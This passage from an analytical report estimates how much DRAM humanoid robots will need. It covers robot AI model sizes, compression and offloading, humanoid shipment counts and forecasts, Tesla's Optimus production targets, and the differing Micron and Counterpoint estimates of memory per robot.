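Larger models are the most obvious possibility. Jiang and colleagues note that bigger vision-language-action models tend to do better at their tasks, and they calculated how fast larger versions of π0 could run. On Jetson Thor, a version with 9.1 billion parameters would run 3.9 times a second, and one with 16.7 billion would run only 2.1 times. A version with 81 billion would need about 160 GB and would not fit in Thor's memory. The speeds are theoretical upper limits. In a comparison on a desktop graphics card, well-optimised software reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed.

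Nvidia's B100, a data-centre chip, could run the 81-billion-parameter version almost ten times a second because its HBM has a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second, 29 times that of Jetson Thor. The LPDDR in current robot computers is far too slow for models of this size, but robots could use them if it became much faster.

A robot may also need to remember what happened earlier, for example where it put an object. Suppose π0 kept the full KV cache for one moment per second, at 14 MB each. It would need about 14 GB for 1,000 moments (17 minutes) and about 140 GB for 10,000 (not quite three hours). But the processor has to read and process this history, which would slow π0 on Jetson Thor from 19 runs a second to 1.3 with 1,000 moments. So this way of remembering becomes too slow well before it fills the memory.

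π0.7 avoids most of the cost by compressing its history. It looks at up to six past images per camera, one second apart, and reduces them to the same number of tokens as a single image. In tests of tasks that require remembering, it did as well as or better than earlier models that Physical Intelligence had trained for those tasks. That covers only a few seconds of images, though, and a household robot might need to remember much more. It could store older events as text or pictures in flash and load them when needed, which would require little DRAM.

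Running several models at once may be a more realistic way to use a large memory. A planner or world model that runs every few seconds stays in memory all the time but uses little bandwidth. The following estimates compare two hypothetical humanoids. One runs a single 3-billion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter. The other runs all three π0.7 models at 2 bytes per parameter and keeps 1,000 past moments. The figures for the operating system and the simpler robot's camera buffers are assumptions.

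| Use of memory | Simple robot | Demanding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 GB | 48 GB |
| Past moments | close to 0 | 14 GB |
| Camera images | 0.5 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Map | 0.15 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Operating system and other software | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Total | about 8 GB | about 76 GB |

The demanding robot would need about twice the 39 GB average that Counterpoint forecasts for 2030, but well under half the 200 GB that Micron's chief executive expects. Most of its memory holds model weights, which are also the easiest part to shrink.

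### Compression and smaller models

Quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, saves both capacity and bandwidth. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of a model, and going to 4 bits halves it again. Xu and colleagues tried this on Jetson Thor with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The fastest version of π0.5 mixed 4-bit and 8-bit weights. The weights in its three main stages took up about 1.9 GB, compared with 6.3 GB for a 16-bit and 32-bit version on an AMD computer.

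Compression also made the models faster. With specialised software, π0.5 took 73 ms per run at 16 bits and 44 ms with compressed weights. GR00T N1.7 went from 81 to 46 ms. Better software had already saved π0.5 more time than compression did, cutting each run from 318 to 73 ms.

The compressed models produced slightly different commands from the 16-bit versions. Xu and colleagues compared the two on a similarity scale where 1 means that two sets of commands point in exactly the same direction. At 8 bits, both models scored at least 0.998. At 4 bits, π0.5 typically scored 0.998 but fell to 0.93 on the worst of 11 camera scenes. Whether such differences matter depends on the task. A small error can grow when the robot acts on it and responds to the result, and comparing single sets of commands doesn't capture this. *LoopQ* tests compressed models while they control a robot continuously, which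 should be a better test of whether the differences matter.

The specialised 4-bit software worked for only two of the 18 models, so many robot makers can't yet get its full benefit. This looks temporary, since nothing about the other models obviously prevents the software from working with them.

Developers can also make the models smaller. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 GB of memory, on a desktop graphics card with almost four times the memory bandwidth of Jetson Thor. It did well on a standard set of simulated tasks, which shows that a narrow task can require little memory, but it may not cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

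Another method is distillation, in which a model learns from the output of other models. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models that specialised in making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes. The new model matched the specialists and was faster at laundry and boxes. A robot can therefore do many jobs without holding a separate large model for each.

High memory prices give companies a reason to use these savings. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the T3000, a version of Thor with 32 GB of memory instead of 128 GB but the same bandwidth of 273 GB per second. Nvidia says the T3000 runs language, vision-language-action and world models about as fast as the 128 GB version, and recommends it for reducing costs while memory is expensive. This is fairly strong evidence that bandwidth limits today's robot models more than capacity does. Nvidia plans to start selling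 the T3000 in early 2027, along with a 16 GB version for simpler machines.

### What a robot can leave to a data centre

A robot could need even less memory if its models ran on a server. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* argues that delay rules this out, because sending data to the cloud and back would make fine hand movements impossible. Jiang and colleagues' calculations suggest that this is too strong. A server chip is so much faster than a robot's computer that it can make up for the time the data spends on the network:

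| Where π0 runs | Time from camera image to commands |
|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, on the robot | 53 ms |
| B100 server nearby, over WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 server nearby, over 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 server nearby, over 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre, over 4G | 273 ms |

But the calculations assume a steady connection, and a real one can slow down or fail. A humanoid that loses its balance has a fraction of a second to react, and if it is carrying something heavy near a person, it can't wait for the network to recover. Many people also won't want a robot to send video of their homes to a company's servers. Reliability and privacy seem to be better reasons than average delay for keeping control on board.

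The part of the software that has to stay on the robot may be quite small. Nvidia divides a humanoid's software into layers. Motor control needs the fastest response, followed by perception and movement planning, then high-level reasoning. Helix's fast model has 80 million parameters, which would take up only 0.16 GB at 2 bytes each. A factory with a reliable network could run the larger models on its own server and keep a model of that size on each robot, with software that stops the robot safely if the connection fails. Conversation and planning could run in a more distant data centre, where companies already train models and combine what their robots have learned.

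Splitting a single model between robot and server works less well. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's language model on a server and its action head on the robot. The robot would have to download the language model's KV cache before every set of commands, which would take 44 ms over WiFi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. In most cases the split would be slower than running everything on board.

Offloading would also save battery power. Jetson Thor uses 40 to 130 watts, and a materials scientist at Seoul National University told SK Hynix that using too much power for AI computing makes it hard to leave enough for movement. But the robot maker or its customer would have to pay for the server for as long as the robot is in use.

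Robots that share a server can share one copy of a model's weights. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100 can run π0 about 314 times a second, enough for roughly 30 robots at ten runs a second each. The server would need about 5 GB for the weights, whereas 30 robots running the model on board would need 30 copies, or about 160 GB. The server's memory would count as data-centre demand, so offloading would reduce the robots' total in Musk's comparison and add a smaller amount to the total for everything else.

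## How many humanoid robots are built, and how many are forecast

Robot makers shipped about 17,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Three research firms put the figure for the first half of 2026 at between 19,000 and 25,000, while Chinese industry groups put it much higher. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by August 2026, mostly for its own use. Current forecasts for 2030 range from about 550,000 to 1.2 million robots a year.

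### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 world total of about 17,000 humanoids comes from a market study published in March 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the study counted about 14,400 Chinese humanoids and put their share of the world total at 84.7%. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, made about a third of the world total. Its stock market prospectus lists 5,716 humanoids built that year, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 booked as sales. Fewer were booked than shipped because some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of December. UBTech, in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids.

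For the first half of 2026, the highest count is more than twice the lowest:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | nearly 300% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | not given |
| Chinese national industry group (Chinese makers only) | over 40,000 | not given |

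ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of these counts. IDC's figures are from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's growth rate is from China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026).

The research firms' counts seem more reliable than the national industry group's. 廖 notes that the group did not disclose its method, and its total is hard to reconcile with the figures for individual makers. Counterpoint attributes about 16,700 robots to the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree. To reach the group's total of 40,000, the other makers would have had to ship more than 23,000, but the next largest shipped only about 1,100. Part of the gap may come from the definition of a humanoid. Counterpoint seems to count two-armed robots on wheels, and a looser definition would include more machines.

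杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, gives Counterpoint's figures by maker. All five companies are Chinese:

| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Leju | 650 | 2.9% |
| All others | about 3,000 | 14% |

IDC credits AgiBot with fewer robots, just over 8,600, even though its world total is higher.

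Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC puts China's share at 77.9%, but it seems to count robots that went to customers in China rather than robots made there. Smart Analytics Global puts China's share of demand at just over 85%. Chinese companies' share of shipments was 84.7% in 2025, but that figure comes from a different study, so part of the rise may reflect different methods.

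Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research, education and data collection together took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% guided visitors or customers, 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses. AgiBot, for example, has more than 300 robots performing and leading tours at a theme park in southern China, and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. Small models such as Unitree's G1 sell best for these purposes. A robot that performs dance routines has little use for a large vision-language-action model, so the current mix of customers probably keeps average memory per robot low.

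Shipments are still growing quickly. Counterpoint's growth rate implies that makers shipped about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025. If the total for that year was 17,000, they shipped about 11,500 in the second half, and the 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 would be 1.9 times as many. Growth at the same rate in the second half would bring the 2026 total to about 64,000, somewhat more than the 55,000 implied by Counterpoint's memory forecast.

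### Optimus production

Tesla's robots hardly affect the shipment counts because the company has kept most of them. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Information that Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000.

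In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped an average of about 370 humanoids a week and Unitree about 270. Tesla may therefore already be building humanoids about as fast as the two market leaders. Most of Tesla's robots are used for testing, training and data collection. The few that work in its factories stay in supervised areas and do specific tasks that engineers have programmed. Shipment counts leave out the robots Tesla keeps, which contain as much DRAM as any it sells, so they somewhat understate the memory that humanoids use.

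Tesla's own reports give no production numbers. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed Optimus lines in California and Texas as under construction, without giving a capacity for either. According to the update, the first robots would go to the "Optimus Academy" to collect training data. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla's 21 October update described the California line as in "Early Ramp" but again gave no output target.

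On the earnings call that day, Musk said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line in Fremont, California, that can make 1 million robots a year, reports Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. He said reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take "a year, maybe longer". Even if all goes well, 2028 would be the first full year at 1 million.

Musk expected the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the problems Tesla has to solve first. The AI architecture still needs work, and the robot must not wear out after a month. The hands are especially difficult, because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive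 constant wear. Tesla's cars collect data for self-driving, but it has no similarly large fleet of robots collecting data for Optimus. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks in the Academy. At 1,000 a week, that would take ten to twenty weeks.

In early December Musk again put large-scale production of Optimus around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk did not say how many robots Tesla would build, and that Tesla's report still shows a dash instead of a capacity figure.

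On its second-quarter call in July 2026, Tesla said it was planning a separate plant in Austin, Texas, to make 10 million Optimus 4 robots a year, compared with 1 million a year for the current Optimus 3, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla built about 1.7 million vehicles in the year to June 2026 and had delivered 9.7 million in its whole history, fewer than the number of robots the Austin plant would make in a year.

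In the transcript published by AllMind, Musk calls Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla has ever made. A new electric car can use wheels, mirrors and window glass from existing suppliers, but he says that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain". Tesla has had to set one up or make the parts itself. According to The Information's report, some suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose, which suggests that supply remains a serious problem.

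### Earlier Optimus targets

Musk has fallen far short of his robot production targets. In 2025 he described an internal plan to build roughly 10,000 that year but thought "several thousand" was more likely, according to Finxter's blog post *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!*. In March 2025 he told Tesla employees that the company hoped to build about 5,000 that year and about 50,000 in 2026. In October 2025 he planned to have a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

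| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 2025 | Tesla seems to have published no total, but was still making only a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| A million-a-year line by the end of 2026 | Most of the line installed by October 2026, with the full rate at least a year away |

Tesla almost certainly missed its 2025 target of 5,000 robots, which required an average of about 100 a week, more than it was making even in the spring of 2026. If it averaged 500 a week from July to December 2026, it would make 13,000 robots in those six months, about a quarter of its target for the year.

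Tesla has come much closer to its schedule for installing equipment. Building a production line mostly takes money and construction, which Tesla has experience with, whereas output depends on hands, gears and software that are still changing. Output could also grow quickly after a late start. 李's *机器人也来“抢”芯片！特斯拉下调 AI5/AI6 存储规格* reports that Musk has said Optimus production will follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Still, given this record, it seems reasonable to expect the weekly output of 20,000 later than Musk does.

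### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The investment bank Goldman Sachs raised its forecasts sharply in 2026. 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍*, reports the new base case, which gives yearly shipments:

| Year | Earlier forecast | New forecast | New as a multiple of old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 1.5 |
| 2030 | 256,000 | 890,000 | 3.5 |
| 2035 | about 1.4 million | about 6.5 million | 4.7 |

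The figure for 2026 looks a little high. To reach it, makers would have to ship 50,000 to 56,000 robots in the second half of the year, based on the three research firms' counts. That is at least twice as many as in the first half. In the forecast, shipments then grow by about 86% a year until 2030 and 49% a year from then until 2035.

Goldman expects slow adoption before 2030. The bank forecasts trials in industry and commerce from 2027 to 2029, then mass adoption between 2030 and 2035 as the technology matures and costs fall, according to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点* (2026). It expects warehouses to adopt the robots first, led by Amazon and Walmart, followed by car factories. Carmakers have already automated most welding but still rely on people for final assembly and sorting parts.

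The forecast also depends on robots becoming much cheaper. Goldman values the 2035 market at $138 billion, or about $21,000 per robot. Its earlier forecast, according to 金融界, was $38 billion, or about $28,000 per robot. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids, including services, was about 820 million yuan in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per robot. Small humanoids already sell for less than $21,000, but a robot that can replace a warehouse worker will probably need stronger motors, better hands and a larger computer.

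Factories would also have to expand enormously. Goldman expects China to ship 3.33 million humanoids in 2035, 77% of them for its own market. The rest of the world would ship about 3.1 million, although it now makes only a few percent of the total. UBTech, one of the larger makers, could build just over 6,000 robots a year at the end of 2025. Many other companies in China could add capacity, since more than 140 were developing humanoids in 2025, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026).

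At its full rate, Tesla's Fremont line alone would make more humanoids than Goldman expects worldwide in 2030, and the Austin plant would make more than Goldman expects worldwide in 2035. If Tesla reaches even the Fremont rate by 2030 and finds buyers, Goldman's forecast for that year will be much too low.

Other current forecasts for 2030 are in the same range. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000, Counterpoint's memory forecast implies about 550,000, and the highest commonly quoted estimate is 1.2 million. Goldman's earlier figure of 256,000 now looks too low, since shipments would reach it by growing only about 40% a year from 2026.

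The forecasts for 2035 are much less certain. Goldman had already raised its forecast fourfold in early 2024, to 1.4 million, and after a second increase it is about nineteen times the original. The robots that would justify the new number, able to do many warehouse jobs reliably for about $21,000, do not exist yet.

Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that about 1 billion humanoids would be in use by 2050. Its often-quoted figure of 930 million is the number of those that would do industrial and commercial work, not yearly sales. The bank expected adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s. It also expected the price of a humanoid in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050, so its forecast doesn't depend on robots as cheap as those in Goldman's forecast.

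If each robot lasts ten years, keeping 930 million in service would take about 93 million new ones a year, roughly the number of cars and trucks the world builds today. Going from Goldman's 6.5 million in 2035 to 93 million in 2050 would require growth of about 19% a year. That is slower than the growth Goldman expects before 2035, but it would have to continue for fifteen years.

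## March to October 2026: two estimates of memory per robot

Demand depends as much on the memory in each robot as on the number of robots, and the two best-known estimates of that memory differ about fivefold. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, expects humanoids to need roughly as much memory as self-driving cars, which he says usually have more than 200 GB of DRAM. Counterpoint expects the average humanoid of 2030 to have 39 GB.

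### Micron's comparison with cars

Engineers grade cars from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with no need for human controls. An L2 car can steer and keep its speed while the driver watches the road. "L2+" is an informal name for more capable L2 systems. An L3 car drives itself in some conditions but may signal the driver to take over. An L4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within a certain area or in certain conditions.

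Mehrotra made the first of his three statements on 18 March, in Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). He told investors that the average car had about 16 GB of DRAM and less than L2 capability, while L4 cars required over 300 GB. He said humanoids would run on "a compute platform that rivals that of a high-end L4-capable automobile" and would therefore need a lot of memory and storage, but he gave no figure in gigabytes for robots.

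On Micron's next call, on 24 June, Mehrotra said that humanoids "carry 10 times the amount of memory as an average L2+ vehicle" (Micron, 2026). Although he used the present tense, he can't have been describing the average robot on sale in 2026. Counterpoint estimates that robot has 19 GB, only slightly more than Micron's figure for the average car.

The tenfold ratio is hard to convert into gigabytes from that call alone. Mehrotra also said that cars at L2+ and above had over five times the memory and storage of an average vehicle, but that ratio combines DRAM and flash, and much of the difference may be flash. Applying it to the 16 GB he gave in March yields at least 80 GB for an L2+ car and 800 GB for a humanoid, which may overstate their DRAM.

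The fivefold ratio also cannot be relative to this year's average across all cars. Mehrotra said that cars at L2+ and above would make up over 20% of vehicles this year. If a fifth of all cars had five times the average amount, they would hold all the memory and storage in cars, leaving none for the other four-fifths. He presumably meant an average from an earlier year, or the average car without these features. Either way, his remarks don't support the 800 GB figure.

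The third statement, on 30 September, is clearer. *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点* (鲍, 2026) reports that Mehrotra said cars at L4 and above usually need more than 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of flash, an order of magnitude more than today's L2+ and L3 cars. That implies roughly 20 GB of DRAM for an L2+ car, and the tenfold difference is consistent with the June statement. 快科技 quotes him as saying that humanoids would likely need similar levels of memory and storage.

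| Date | What Mehrotra said about cars | What he said about humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Average car about 16 GB, L4 car over 300 GB | Computer rivals that of a high-end L4 car |
| 24 June | L2+ and above have over 5 times the memory and storage of an average car | 10 times the memory of an average L2+ car |
| 30 September | L4 and above usually over 200 GB | Likely similar to L4 and above |

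Mehrotra's figure for L4 cars fell from over 300 GB in March to over 200 GB in September. Both are lower limits, so they don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the benchmark is quite rough. He gave figures in gigabytes only for cars. The robot's figure comes from his comparison of robots with cars, and he qualified the most precise version of that comparison with "likely".

Mehrotra also placed the demand some years away. In March he spoke of 20 years of growth in robotics, and in June of a "multi-decade" cycle that would begin in the latter part of this decade. In September, according to 钛媒体's *美光科技CEO：除了数据中心，下一个巨大的增量市场将是物理AI*, he said that "physical AI" (AI that controls cars, robots and other machines) would be a very important source of memory demand by the end of the decade, as both the number of machines and the memory in each increased.

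### Headlines that went further

Some reports turned the comparison into a firm number for robots. The headline of PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs, Micron says driverless cars and humanoid bots* states that both will "soon" use 300 GB each. The article quotes Mehrotra accurately, but in those quotations he gives the 300 GB figure only for L4 cars.

According to TechSpot's report on the September call, *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026), each humanoid would need "at least around 200GB" of DRAM, and Micron expected physical AI and humanoids to become bigger drivers of demand than AI data centres. In the accounts by 鲍 and 钛媒体, Mehrotra called physical AI the next huge market besides data centres, without ranking the two.

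TechSpot's figures make the stronger version implausible for this decade. The article cites forecasts of 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030. At 200 GB each, they would need 0.05 to 0.24 exabytes of DRAM a year. Servers are getting about 15 exabytes this year, based on Gartner's figure for their share of DRAM and the best estimate of world output. Even the highest robot forecast comes to less than 2% of that amount.

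The same arithmetic counts against the headline's suggestion that robots could keep memory expensive if spending on AI collapsed. A 2% fall in server demand would free more memory than 1.2 million such robots would use. Robots might support prices in the 2030s, which is closer to what Mehrotra said.

### What Micron's estimate rests on

In his March and June remarks, Mehrotra didn't break down what would fill a humanoid's memory. Gasgoo offered its own explanation in an article about the June statement. An L2+ car makes a limited range of decisions, such as keeping its lane or braking in an emergency, on roads with clear boundaries and rules. A humanoid has to process data from hundreds of sensors, balance, use its hands and find its way around homes and warehouses that nobody has arranged for it. It also has to run a large vision-language-action model on board and keep learning from what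 happens.

Gasgoo calls the tenfold ratio inevitable but gives no calculation. Most of these reasons add little DRAM, because sensor readings and maps are small, and records that a robot keeps for later learning can go into flash. The main reason for a large memory is therefore the AI models, but most of today's open models take up only 1 to 16 GB.

The comparison with L4 cars is more persuasive than the list of sensors. An L4 car already has to understand its surroundings and act in real time with no human ready to step in. A humanoid working alone in a house would have to do the same, and its tasks would be more varied than driving. If carmakers need more than 200 GB for one task, a robot that cooks, cleans and carries things could plausibly need as much.

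But the car figures seem to cover the whole vehicle. In March, Mehrotra linked the growth of car memory to "smart cabin" features as well as driver assistance, so the 300 GB probably includes memory for screens, voice assistants and entertainment. L4 cars also tend to carry backup computers, because no driver can take over if the main computer fails at speed. A humanoid needs no dashboard, and its maker may decide it doesn't need a full second computer.

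A car can also power more chips. An electric car's battery holds tens of times as much energy as a humanoid's, so 100 watts of computing barely affects the car's range but noticeably shortens the time the robot can work between charges. These differences mean that a robot with a computer as capable as an L4 car's could have considerably less memory than the car, but they don't show that 200 GB is wrong for a humanoid.

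Micron sells memory, and its revenue in the fiscal year that ended on 3 September 2026 was $133.2 billion, 3.5 times the previous year's, according to 鲍. Investors know that memory booms have often ended in a glut, and a second large market after data centres makes the current boom look more durable. Gasgoo makes a similar point, that robots let Micron present itself as less dependent on any single market. Robots can't matter much to Micron's sales yet, since the unit that serves cars and embedded devices accounted for 11% of revenue in both the March and June reports.

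Mehrotra's public figures are also sometimes at the high end of estimates. TechSpot reports that he told CNBC in August that demand for memory chips was 50% higher than supply. That would be a shortfall of a third of demand, compared with Gartner's 6.3% and TrendForce's 1 to 2%. He may have been counting everything customers ask for, and during a shortage they tend to ask for more than they need. His figures for robots would be high for a similar reason if they are based on the most ambitious designs customers describe to Micron.

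Still, Micron probably knows more about those designs than outside analysts do, because robot makers have to discuss memory with suppliers well before production. The Korea Daily reports that Micron is already sending out LPDDR6 samples to win this market. The 200 GB figure seems to be an informed estimate for advanced robots several years from now, though Micron has a commercial interest in it.

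### Counterpoint's forecast

Counterpoint published its forecast on 11 October, eleven days after Micron's call. It expects humanoids to need 8,300 terabits of DRAM in 2026 and 172,000 terabits in 2030. According to 권, the "blended" amount per robot, an average across all models weighted by unit sales, rises from 19 to 39 GB. Another journalist named 권 (2026), in *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략*, simply calls it the average per robot.

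Both journalists reproduce a Counterpoint chart whose title refers to DRAM for robot "brains", meaning their onboard computers. The forecast therefore seems to exclude the servers that train the robots' models, which makes it suitable for comparison with Musk's claim.

The accounts don't give the number of robots, but it can be calculated by dividing total memory by memory per robot. The 2026 total implies about 55,000 robots at 19 GB each. The 2030 total of 172,000 terabits, or 21.5 million GB, implies about 551,000 robots at 39 GB each.

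| | 2026 | 2030 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM | 8,300 Tb | 172,000 Tb | 20.7 times | 113% |
| DRAM per robot | 19 GB | 39 GB | 2.1 times | 20% |
| Robots (calculated) | 55,000 | 551,000 | 10.1 times | 78% |

Rounding hardly affects the result. If 19 GB was rounded from a value between 18.5 and 19.5 GB, the 2026 figure is between 53,000 and 56,000 robots. If 39 GB was rounded from a value between 38.5 and 39.5 GB, the 2030 figure is between 544,000 and 558,000.

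The forecast twentyfold increase therefore consists of about ten times as many robots, up from 55,000, each with twice as much memory. Even if memory per robot didn't grow, total demand would still rise about tenfold.

The number of robots for 2026 looks realistic, since Counterpoint estimates that makers had shipped over 22,000 by the end of June. The number for 2030 is at the cautious end of current forecasts. With Goldman Sachs's forecast of 890,000 robots and Counterpoint's estimate of 39 GB per robot, demand in 2030 would be 35 million GB instead of 21.5 million. That is still less than a thousandth of this year's world DRAM output.

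Counterpoint attributes the growth in memory per robot to newer kinds of AI model. According to 권's report of the forecast, it also expects demand for Nvidia's chips in robots to keep growing as the models improve, along with demand for chips that carmakers such as Tesla and China's Xpeng design for themselves.

The choice of processor affects the average because Nvidia sells its robot computers with fixed amounts of memory. Jetson Thor comes with 64 or 128 GB, and Nvidia plans to add versions with 32 and 16 GB in early 2027. Tesla and Xpeng can choose their own amounts. Counterpoint's average of 39 GB is therefore partly a prediction about which Nvidia computers robot makers will buy.

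### Terabits printed as terabytes

The first reports of the forecast, in Korean and English, all gave the totals in terabits. Two wrote "Tbit", which is hard to misread, while the article by 권 that describes the "blended" figure used "Tb". Later reports by 快科技 and 凤凰网科技 on Musk's reply used terabytes, which makes the forecast eight times too large.

快科技's article also contains the figures that reveal the error, since it gives the correct 19 and 39 GB per robot:

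| | If the totals are in terabits | If they are in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM in 2026 | 1.04 petabytes | 8.3 petabytes |
| Robots in 2026 | 55,000 | 437,000 |
| Total DRAM in 2030 | 21.5 petabytes | 172 petabytes |
| Robots in 2030 | 551,000 | 4.4 million |

To reach 437,000 humanoids in 2026, makers would have to ship about 415,000 in the second half of the year, nearly nineteen times as many as Counterpoint counted in the first half. The 4.4 million for 2030 would be almost four times the highest forecast that TechSpot cites. Only the terabit version fits the shipment data, so it is almost certainly the right one.

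The mistake makes Counterpoint's forecast look closer to Musk's claim than it is. Correctly converted, the forecast for 2030 is about 0.05% of this year's world DRAM output. If the figure is misread as terabytes, the share is 0.4%. Both shares are tiny, so Counterpoint and Musk disagree whichever unit is used, but anyone who uses the wrong one to estimate chipmakers' sales will get a figure eight times too high.

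### Why 39 GB and 200 GB can both be right

Micron's figures for cars show how much more memory an advanced model can need than an average one. In March, Mehrotra put the average car at 16 GB and an L4 car at more than 300 GB, about nineteen times as much. The world builds roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year. At 16 GB each, they would need 1.4 exabytes of DRAM. At 300 GB each, they would need 27 exabytes, about two-thirds of world output, so the L4 figure would greatly overstate what carmakers buy today.

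Advanced models can also take a long time to become typical. Micron expects cars at L2+ and above to exceed 40% of vehicles by 2030, which could still leave more than half below that level. Humanoids may change faster because the industry is young and has few old designs to sell. But many buyers want a robot for shows, teaching or research and have no obvious reason to pay for a computer like an L4 car's.

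A small share of advanced robots is enough to produce Counterpoint's average. Suppose that some of the humanoids built in 2030 have 200 GB, as in Mehrotra's comparison, and all the others are simpler machines with the same smaller amount:

| DRAM in each simpler robot | Share of 200 GB robots needed for a 39 GB average |
|---|---|
| 8 GB | 16% |
| 16 GB | 12.5% |
| 32 GB | 4% |

Counterpoint's forecast average of 39 GB would be correct if one humanoid in eight, or about 69,000 of the 551,000, had the 200 GB that Micron estimates and the rest had 16 GB. So a robot maker could be right to tell Micron that its next model needs 200 GB without contradicting Counterpoint's forecast.

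The technical estimates of about 8 GB for a simple robot and 76 GB for a demanding one give some independent support for Counterpoint's figure. A market split evenly between the two would average 42 GB, roughly the same as Counterpoint's average, without any robot having 200 GB. This is only a rough check, since both estimates involve assumptions and the real mix in 2030 is unknown.

The price of memory is another reason for a wide range. DRAM sold for about $19 per gigabyte on average in the third quarter of 2026, going by revenue and estimated output. At that price, 39 GB costs about $740 and 200 GB about $3,800. The 200 GB would be 3.5% of the price of a full-size robot that brings in $110,000, as UBTech's did in 2025, and 18% of the price of a $21,000 robot, the average implied by Goldman's forecast for 2035. Makers of cheap robots will therefore try hard to use less memory, at least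 until memory prices fall.

The two estimates may also refer to different years. Counterpoint's is for 2030, while Mehrotra didn't say when a robot would have as much memory as an L4 car. If memory per robot kept growing at the 20% a year in Counterpoint's forecast, the average would pass 200 GB around 2039, well within the 20 years of growth that Mehrotra described in March.

Counterpoint's figure is better for estimating total demand in 2030 because the demand formula needs an average over every robot sold. It could still be much too low if one company builds advanced robots in very large numbers. Counterpoint's implied 551,000 humanoids are little more than half of what Tesla's Fremont line could make in a year at full capacity, so the forecast leaves little room for Tesla to meet its targets. If Tesla built 1 million Optimus robots with 200 GB each on top of Counterpoint's total, the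 2030 average would rise from 39 GB to about 143 GB, and total demand would be ten times as high.

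## July to November 2026: Tesla cuts the memory in its chips

In October 2026, Tesla cut the planned memory of its next two robot chips by a third. Musk said this was because Tesla couldn't otherwise get enough memory to build Optimus in large numbers, and because memory had become very expensive. He announced the cuts less than four weeks before he predicted that robots would need more memory than everything else on Earth.

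| Chip | Main use | Original plan | First cut | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | Optimus | 144 GB | 72 GB (1 October) | 96 GB (2 October) |
| AI6 | Optimus and data centres | 216 GB | 144 GB (1 October) | 144 GB |
| AI4.5 | Cars | 32 GB | 24 GB (22 November) | Tesla reportedly cancelled the chip (2 December) |

### The Micron allocation

On Tesla's July earnings call, Musk thanked Micron for "a very significant allocation on reasonable terms", according to AllMind's transcript. An allocation is future production that a chipmaker reserves for one customer. Neither company seems to have published the size of Tesla's allocation, but Musk said Micron was making room for Tesla "in the years to come", so it probably covers several years.

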